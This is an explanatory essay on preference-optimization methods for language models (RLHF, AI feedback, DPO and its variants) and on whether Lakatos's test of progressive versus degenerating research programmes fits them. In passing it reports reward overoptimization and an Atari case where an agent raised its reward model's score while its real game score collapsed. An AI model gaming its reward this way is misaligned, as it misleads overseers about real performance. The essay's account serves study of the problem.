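# Is preference optimization a progressive or a degenerating research programme?

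## What are RLHF, AI feedback and direct preference optimization?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that judges pick. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Researchers then began to change its parts. AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model, direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning, and dozens of variants of DPO have followed. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged a series of changes like this one by whether they lead to new predictions or merely patch what has failed. Applying his test here requires knowing something about what each method computes.

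A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Post-training is everything that developers do to a model between those two states, and preference optimization is one part of it.

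One reason to train a model on comparisons rather than on examples of good answers is that comparing is easier. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people can often choose between two answers when they would struggle to write an ideal one, and that politeness, tone or harmlessness rarely comes down to a single correct text that a model could copy. The idea is older than its use on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots on tasks that a person can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a body very unlike a human's.

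### The RLHF pipeline

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it from GPT-3 in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts that they had made up themselves or that customers had sent to OpenAI. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers, with the same next-token objective as before, until it answered in roughly the style of the contractors. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the model that further training will change. A frozen copy of it is the reference model, from which the policy should not drift too far.

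In the second step, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they put between four and nine answers in order of quality. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next token, they had replaced with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer.

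Something has to connect scores to choices, since the contractors never gave any scores of this kind. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first answer.

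Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences between scores but never their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues note, and the zero point is a matter of convention. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where A is the answer the judge chose. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the judge picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the judge picked the other, so choices to which the model assigned a low probability change it more.

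The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judges share a single scale on which every answer has one position. Preferences therefore cannot be circular, and disagreement between judges is treated as noise around a shared score. Disagreement was fairly common in the InstructGPT project, where contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth with 69.6%. Such a reward model predicts a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would.

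The third step is the reinforcement learning. It used about 31,000 further prompts and no new human labels. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while limiting the size of each change. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

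where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). If the policy has not changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The constant β sets the price of moving away.

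Without that penalty, the method tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from answers that mostly came from the supervised model, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike those answers. If such text happens to score high, an unconstrained policy will learn to produce it, and past some point higher scores go with worse answers, a failure known as overoptimization. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. Developers can also repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models.

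### When a model supplies the judgments

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a language model do part of the judging. They gave this feedback model a conversation, two candidate replies marked A and B, and a principle for choosing the less harmful one, drawn at random for each comparison from a list of 16. They used the feedback model's probabilities of writing "A" or "B" next as the label. If the feedback model put 80% on A, the reward model was trained toward 80% rather than 100%.

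From there on, the method uses the same kind of reward model and the same reinforcement learning as RLHF. The training data combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons still labeled by people. Bai and colleagues also changed the first step of the pipeline. They had the model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, then used the rewritten versions for supervised fine-tuning.

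Using a model as a judge can distort the labels. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost 0 or 1, and the resulting policy gave more extreme answers. They therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) used model labels for helpfulness and summaries as well. They found that the order of the two candidates influenced the choice, especially with smaller judges, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

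Lee and colleagues also tried a design with no separate reward model. During reinforcement learning, an off-the-shelf language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. One advantage is that a general-purpose judge isn't trained on a narrow set of answers, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on. Because the judge grades one answer at a time instead of comparing answers, this design is a borderline case of preference optimization.

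### How DPO removes the reward model

AI feedback changes where the labels come from and leaves most of the machinery alone. DPO keeps the labels and changes the machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from exactly the objective above, reward minus β times KL divergence, and use the fact that its best possible solution has a known formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

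In words, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 2 and 1, then at β = 1 the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. At β = 10 that falls to about 52%, close to the reference model's 50%. At β = 0.1 the odds of the first answer over the second are about 22,000 to 1.

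In practice nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) cancels. What is left is a probability of preference that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward at all. The DPO loss for a pair in which the judge chose A over B is minus the logarithm of that probability:

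loss = −log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) ).

This is the reward-model loss from the second step of RLHF, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. Minimizing it trains the policy directly, as if the policy were a reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about one twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which gives a 62% probability that the chosen answer is preferred and a loss of about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69.

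To reach the 73% of the earlier example, the margin would have to be 1, so the gap between the two log-ratios would have to be 10. Small shifts can produce this gap because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. With two answers of 100 tokens each, an average shift of 0.05 per token, up in one and down in the other, is enough. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the policy has become less likely to write the answer that the judge preferred.

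Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy's implied ranking of the pair is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. DPO is appealing in practice because it uses a fixed set of comparisons and an ordinary classification loss, and the policy does not have to generate text during training. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but they can produce different models because RLHF scores fresh answers as the policy changes, while DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset.

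### From 2017 to 2026

The main dates, most of which Lambert covers in a short history of the field, are these:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. About an hour of a person's time is enough for the backflip.
- 2019 and 2020: OpenAI researchers apply the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style and then to summarize.
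- 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper in March and releases ChatGPT in November. Anthropic publishes Constitutional AI in December.
- 2023: The DPO paper appears in May. The first strong models to use it, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, arrive only in the autumn, once their developers have found that DPO needs a lower learning rate (smaller training steps).
- 2024: Variants of DPO multiply. In the autumn the Tülu 3 team coins the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks whether an answer is right, as it can in much of mathematics and coding.
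- 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that owes most of its post-training to verifiable rewards.
- 2026: Several developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

Preference optimization was once nearly the whole of post-training and is now one stage among several, as in two recipes that Lambert describes. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In DeepSeek R1, large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems came early. The last stage combined reward models for general preferences with verifiable rewards to polish the result.

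The preference stage can be harder to find in the most recent recipes. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's engineers first train more than ten specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases supply the reward where a task has a checkable answer. For other tasks, the model being trained judges answers itself using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. This replaces the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used, which is trained on many human comparisons and outputs only a score. The engineers still use some human annotation, which they describe as minimal. Their method is much closer to the direct scoring that Lee and colleagues tried than to InstructGPT's 2022 pipeline.

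A single student model then learns from all the specialists. It writes its own answers, and training reduces a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the student and each specialist. KL divergence, which earlier served to keep a policy close to its starting point, is used here to bring the student closer to its teachers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also merge specialists this way, with nine of them in Kimi K3. *Kimi K3* (2026), which appeared in July, again makes reinforcement learning the highlight of post-training. Recipes still differ a lot between developers, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish theirs in full, so the open reports are only a partial guide to how much human comparison the leading models still receive. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook keeps both reward models and DPO among the standard tools. Lambert favors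 reinforcement learning, which he judges continues to win out over simpler methods such as DPO even though it requires a much larger investment in infrastructure.

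## What makes a research programme progressive or degenerating?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) set out to repair the account of science given by Karl Popper, his colleague at the London School of Economics. For Popper, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and scientists should drop it once they make that observation. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep a theory after such an observation, and with good reason. For example, if the Earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody detected that shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026). By then, astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

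Lakatos held that every theory conflicts with some known observation from the day it appears, so a conflict alone cannot show that a theory is bad. He proposed judging how scientists respond to such conflicts over a series of theories. His method never became standard in philosophy, as Branahl (2024) concedes in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* while trying to extend it. Philosophers still work on it, and *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) collects papers from a conference that marked the centenary of Lakatos's birth.

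### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, took Newton's astronomy as his main example. Its hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Nobody can work out where Mars will be tonight from these four laws alone. An astronomer also has to assume how many bodies there are, how heavy they are, where they were last week, how the air bends their light and how the telescope works. These assumptions form the protective belt. A wrong prediction shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false. Newtonians looked for the fault in the belt, and Lakatos called their rule of leaving the core alone the negative heuristic.

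Newtonian astronomers had a famous success with Uranus. By the 1840s the planet was clearly straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England kept the law of gravitation and changed an assumption in the belt, the number of planets. Each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier saying where to look, and that same night he found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

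Not everyone had treated the core as beyond question. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravitation might not hold exactly at such distances. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, repeats a similar objection from the philosopher Alan Musgrave, that Newtonians had not all decided to treat the law as irrefutable, since some were willing to alter it. Allan adds that Lakatos himself admitted that one can identify a programme's core only in hindsight. A critic can therefore partly choose the verdict by deciding whether to place a failed assumption in the core, which makes the programme look refuted, or in the belt, which makes the failure look like a routine adjustment.

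A programme's positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to change its protective belt, and Lakatos illustrated it with Newton's work. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. His third law rules this out because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly what would have to replace them, so he didn't need failed observations to prompt the early changes. Lakatos considered such foresight the clearest sign that a programme has a positive heuristic.

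### Theoretical and empirical progress

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his best-known paper, defines "progressive" and "degenerating" for a series of theories in which each theory changes the one before it to deal with an anomaly and keeps whatever content of its predecessor has not failed. The series is theoretically progressive if every new theory predicts some novel fact, meaning one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions also turn out to be true. A series is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. A second white swan is not a novel fact in this sense for someone who already knows that one swan is white.

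The Neptune hypothesis meets both criteria. It implied that an unseen planet was in a particular part of the sky, where nobody had any other reason to look for one, and astronomers found it there. The hypothesis also explained why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, but explaining that known anomaly would not have been enough by itself.

Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, was moving around the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies lay even closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for such a planet, which they named Vulcan, but never found it. Adding Vulcan changed the belt in the same way as adding Neptune and was just as testable, and the only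 difference was that astronomers found Neptune.

One failure of this kind does not make a programme degenerate. Lakatos imagined Newtonians who propose a small planet and fail to find it. They suggest that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, send a satellite that detects no cloud, and then question the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He counted the whole sequence as an outstanding success as long as each step adds something new to test and the tests succeed "intermittently", a word that caused trouble later.

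Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a posthumous collection of his papers, distinguishes three ways in which a change can be ad hoc:

- It adds no new testable content.
- It adds new content, but no test bears it out.
- Its new predictions succeed, but the change does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic, so the programme grows by patching.

Patching that happens to work is easy to overlook because it looks like success. An example would be a researcher who changed a training method and found that it scored higher on a benchmark, but could not explain the improvement from the theory. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if it grew only through such patches, even when it anticipated novel facts.

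He also judged a programme against its rivals. A programme progresses while its theory predicts new facts. It degenerates when it can only explain, after the event, discoveries that people made by chance or that a rival programme predicted. Suppose that researchers who train reward models predict a new kind of failure and then find it, and that a year later the developers of a method without reward models derive the same failure from their own equations. The derivation may be correct and useful, but Lakatos would count the discovery in favour of the reward-model programme. A steady run of novel facts in one programme also makes its rival harder to defend, because the rival has to explain each fact without having predicted it.

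A few striking successes can be enough to make a programme progressive. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the example of Halley's comet, which came back after Edmond Halley's death, as he had predicted using Newton's theory. His example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society. When it took place in Russia, they produced an explanation, and Lakatos complained that they added such explanations only to protect the theory from the facts. A programme can lie anywhere between these extremes, and its standing can change over time.

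### What counts as a novel fact?

The distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes depends on what counts as a "novel" fact, and philosophers have given the word at least three meanings. A fact can be novel because nobody knew it when the theory appeared. It can also be novel because neither a rival theory nor common knowledge led anyone to expect it. In the third sense, called use-novelty, a fact is novel if the theory's author did not use it to build the theory.

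Mercury's orbit illustrates why the choice matters. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an unseen planet. Physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years, so if only unknown facts count, explaining it gave the theory no support.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a solution in 1973, and Lakatos accepted it in their joint paper on Copernicus. Under the amended rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a fact is novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and either it was unknown or the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. A known fact can therefore count as novel if the theory explains it as a by-product.

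According to Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988), the philosopher John Worrall expressed the idea as a rule that a fact used to construct a theory cannot also support it. In 1894, for example, the American astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that he could account for Mercury's orbit by changing Newton's inverse-square law very slightly, so that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, so the orbit could not count in favor of the new law. The law needed support from other evidence, and in 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out.

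The table applies the three standards to these cases.

| Fact | Theory it might support | Unknown at the time? | Unpredicted by rivals? | Not used to build the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus strays from its path | Newton's laws plus an unseen planet | No | Yes | No |
| A planet near Le Verrier's position | Newton's laws plus an unseen planet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds | Hall's altered law of gravity | No | Yes | No |
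| Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds | General relativity | No | Yes | Disputed |

The last entry is "disputed" because Einstein had Mercury in mind for years. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated its motion from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. It is hard to settle whether he used Mercury to build the final theory or only to check it. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013), a survey of the debate about prediction, lists it among several famous cases that historians and philosophers have repeatedly evaluated without agreeing.

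Musgrave thought this kind of uncertainty counted against Zahar's whole approach. If novelty depends on how a scientist arrived at a theory, two people who publish the same theory could deserve different amounts of credit, and one would need their biographies to find out. Carrier adds that biographies often don't help. Historians have variously traced Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory to his interest in fizzing gases, in the weight that metals gain when heated, in the makeup of acids, or in diamonds that vanish at high temperatures. Each account removes a different fact from the evidence for his theory. Worrall tried to repair the rule by asking what the programme's methods required, regardless of what the scientist was thinking. Carrier replies that this gives clear answers only in simple cases, such as when someone has adjusted a number to fit the data. He proposes asking instead whether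 a hypothesis explains at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory either gets wrong or does not cover.

A successful prediction may support a theory better than a fit to results already known, because it is a sign that the theory is not overfitted. Given almost any set of measurements, a mathematician can write down a curve that passes through every point. Such a curve follows the random errors as well as the real pattern, so it does badly on the next measurement. Overfitting is one of several reasons Douglas and Magnus discuss for disagreeing with John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, who thought that evidence supports a theory equally well whichever came first.

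Machine learning methods can be overfitted, just as models can. Someone who tries twenty versions of a loss function on one benchmark and publishes the best has fitted the method to that benchmark. A good score there is weak evidence, much weaker than a good score on a test that played no part in the choice. Public preprints make it fairly easy to establish who reported a result first, but it is harder to know what researchers expected, since they usually write the introduction after running the experiments. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who gathers evidence in secret, fits a theory to it and then publicly "predicts" that same evidence. Less deliberate versions of this must be common, so a prediction deserves more weight if it was public before the experiment, or if other people tested it, than if it was first published with the result that confirms it.

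Lakatos gave a theory no credit for facts it was built to explain. According to Douglas and Magnus, most philosophers who still favor prediction are now less strict, and hold that such facts give a theory some support, but less than facts it predicted.

### When the work is mathematical

Lakatos had a separate criterion for research that does not aim to predict observations. He developed it to assess the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had spent years on a mathematical theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea of a degenerating philosophical programme seems to have come before Lakatos's better-known idea of a degenerating scientific programme.

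Carnap had started by asking how far facts can confirm a scientific theory. To answer that, he had to solve several smaller problems, which led to smaller ones still. He and his followers solved many of them, so the programme seemed busy and successful from the inside. But it ended in technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn, and the original question was no nearer to an answer. Lakatos also called it degeneration when, in extreme cases, researchers end up solving only problems "which one has oneself created while trying to solve the original problem".

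Lakatos had no objection to researchers drifting away from their original problem if the new one was more interesting or important. He did object to their replacing a large problem with a small one that their own programme had created.

This criterion may suit preference optimization better than the demand for novel facts, because much of the work consists of derivations and tools. Applying it means asking where a problem came from. If a new loss function fixes a defect that people had already noticed in trained models' answers, it solves a problem that existed before the method did. If the defect exists only because of the previous loss function, and the fix introduces another defect for the next paper to remove, the series begins to look like Carnap's. The criterion also requires judging which problems matter, as does the philosopher Larry Laudan's later proposal to measure scientific progress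 in general by the problems it solves.

### How long should one wait?

The main weakness of Lakatos's test is that it has no deadline. Successes need only be intermittent, and he never said how long the gaps could be. In the radio talk, he said critics should treat new programmes leniently because they may take decades to get off the ground.

Lakatos's best example of patience is the programme of the English chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's followers answered that the samples must be impure and worked on better ways to purify them. By 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas had concluded, after careful measurements, that the idea had no foundation. As Lakatos tells it, everyone had relied on a hidden assumption that chemical methods can separate any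 two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption after 1910. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions. Prout's programme had been in difficulty for about a century, and the decisive step came from a different line of research.

Paul Feyerabend, the critic Lakatos took most seriously, argued that this patience creates a dilemma. If the test requires scientists to leave degenerating programmes and funders to stop paying for them, it will end some programmes that were about to recover, which is the same objection Lakatos raised against Popper. If the test has no such consequences, scientists can stay with any programme for as long as they like. Feyerabend asked why a programme that may wait ten years for its next success shouldn't wait a bit longer. The test would then differ little from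 his own slogan, "anything goes".

Lakatos answered that a philosopher can appraise a programme's current state without advising anyone to quit. He insisted that "the scores of the rival sides" be public at all times, but he thought it honest to work on a losing programme while admitting that it was losing. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. They discussed the problem for years, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain jokes and threats but no developed reply. The encyclopedia still treats it as an open problem.

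The dilemma is a bigger problem for the advice than for the appraisal. We can say what a family of training methods has predicted so far, and how those predictions turned out, without telling any laboratory what to fund. But the appraisal must then rest only on results so far. A programme's supporters can always hope for future confirmations, but these cannot count as progress until they arrive.

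Branahl would deal with part of the problem by adding a third category, the stagnant programme. He has fundamental physics in mind, where theorists may need experiments that nobody can build or afford. To call such a programme degenerating would be to blame the theory for the price of the equipment. He sets four conditions for stagnation:

- Researchers in the field agree that the lack of empirical success has gone on too long to pass as a normal gap.
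- No rival programme is doing better.
- Something outside the researchers' control, such as cost or the limits of technology, prevents the tests, rather than a mistake in the theory.
- The problem is important enough that people keep working on it.

A stagnant programme is neither good nor bad on this account, because there is no evidence to judge it by. Branahl still gives no number of years, and he admits that "Feyerabend wins" whatever figure is proposed. Preference optimization would rarely count as stagnant, because researchers can train two modest-sized models on the same comparisons and see within days which one does better, and this family of methods has plenty of rivals. So when one of its methods has no confirmed prediction, the usual reason cannot be that a test was impossible.

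### Verdicts that did not last

Applying Lakatos's test to live research is risky, as a case from his own circle shows. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with his active help, examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups of people differ in average IQ, one by environment and the other by heredity. Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating by comparison with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn published data from 14 countries showing that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this finding, now known as the Flynn effect, put the environmental programme in the lead. Lakatos's method allows for such reversals, but the encyclopedia still treats this one as embarrassing.

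In the 1992 edition of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited Lakatos and called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. Researchers in symbolic AI tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules and facts that people write down for a computer. They did well on narrow tasks in the early years, then got stuck on everyday common sense. Dreyfus used the term "degenerating" more loosely than Lakatos had. He applied it to a programme that starts out promising but whose methods keep failing on important phenomena, and he put little weight on novel predictions. His verdict has held up well, since the leading AI systems today are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

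Neural networks were also judged harshly. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that the simplest networks, those with a single trainable layer, cannot compute certain basic functions. They also guessed that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful. Interest and funding, already fading, largely went elsewhere. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized an effective way to train several layers at once, and in 2012 a deep network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. An observer in 1975 could fairly have said that neural networks were degenerating, but advising every student to avoid them would have been a serious mistake.

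A shortage of data and fast chips had partly held neural networks back, which resembles the outside limits that Branahl describes. But they would not have met his conditions for stagnation, because symbolic AI was a thriving rival at the time, so his third category would not have prevented the wrong verdict. It is safer to date every verdict and say what evidence would change it.

### Five questions for each method

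Applied to preference optimization, the test comes down to five questions about each method. Neptune shows what a good set of answers looks like.

1. **What failure prompted it?** Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. The answer also identifies the facts that went into building the method, which cannot then count as evidence for it.
2. **What did it change?** Le Verrier and Adams changed the number of planets and left the laws alone. It matters whether a change touches the core or the belt, and whether the programme's own ideas suggested it or someone found it by trial and error.
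3. **What did it newly predict?** There would be a planet in a particular part of the sky. For a method that is mainly mathematics, the matching question is whether it solved a problem that existed before the programme created it.
4. **Did anyone test the prediction, and did it hold?** Galle looked and found the planet within a degree. With Vulcan, astronomers looked and found nothing.
5. **Who foresaw the result?** Le Verrier and Adams did, working from Newton's laws, and no rival theory had led anyone to expect it. If a rival had announced the planet first, a Newtonian explanation of it afterwards would have counted for little.

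## What does preference optimization hold fixed, and what does it let change?

The people who built preference optimization didn't launch it as a research programme in Lakatos's sense or write down a hard core, so any core we assign to it is a reconstruction. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) sets a precedent by reconstructing a core and a belt for a neighboring field, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) defines the core as whatever all the theories in a series assume, and the belt as whatever changes from one theory to the next.

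Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind came closest to writing down a core in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Reviewing a paper, for example, usually takes far less work than writing it. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as giving it.

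The same paper contains something like a positive heuristic, a table that matches five expected problems with ten approaches to them. One of the problems is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in the reward model. In an Atari experiment reproduced in the paper, an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept improving by that model's estimate while its real game score plummeted. One suggested approach is to keep collecting feedback during training. For tasks too hard for people to judge alone, the paper proposes training AI assistants to help them. A person judging a machine-written novel might have one model summarize the plot and another check the grammar. Under this heuristic, giving AI a part in the judging is an expected development.

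DPO is harder to classify. Leike and colleagues counted the separate reward model as an advantage, because developers can check the goal separately from the behavior and later substitute a more capable agent. DPO loses this advantage because it has no separate reward model. It was derived from the RLHF objective, so whether it grew out of the programme's own ideas depends on whether that objective belongs to the programme's heuristic.

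### Three candidates for the core

Preference optimization methods all assume that judgments of outputs carry enough information to train on. This is weaker than assuming that a model can learn what people want from comparisons of outputs, because comparisons are the usual form of the data but some methods don't use them. KTO, usually listed as a DPO variant, needs only single answers marked good or bad. *REFA* (2024), which describes its method as "multi-preference optimization", uses several answers to each prompt, each with a numerical rating. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of RLHF's flaws, treats ratings and labels as ordinary forms of feedback.

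A second candidate is the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that one score per answer can sum up the comparisons. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a judge prefers the first. Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, because a policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C.

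*Generative Reward Models* (2024) also drops the single score, using a language model to predict preferences between pairs. Both papers start from the same kind of preference data as RLHF, and the first keeps "human feedback" in its title even though it presents its method as a substantial departure. Few people in the field would describe these methods as rival programmes, as they would be if the single score were part of the core.

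The last candidate is that training should push a model toward higher scores while keeping it near a reference model. Some DPO variants drop the reference model and are still called preference optimization. *SimPO* (2024) replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the policy alone, and adds a target margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. *ORPO* (2024) also drops the reference model, and combines a comparison of odds with ordinary next-token training on the chosen answers. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of such methods, describes this next-token term as regularization, so in a sense ORPO still keeps the model near something, though it uses the chosen answers instead of an earlier model. SimPO's loss has neither a reference model nor a next-token term.

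The KL penalty is a safeguard against an unreliable reward model, so it belongs in the protective belt, and researchers have changed it freely. Removing it created a bias against longer answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum of negative terms and there was no longer a reference model to compare against. Averaging over tokens corrects for this, but according to *REFA* a subtler shortcut based on length remains. This looks like the kind of self-made problem Lakatos complained of in Carnap's work.

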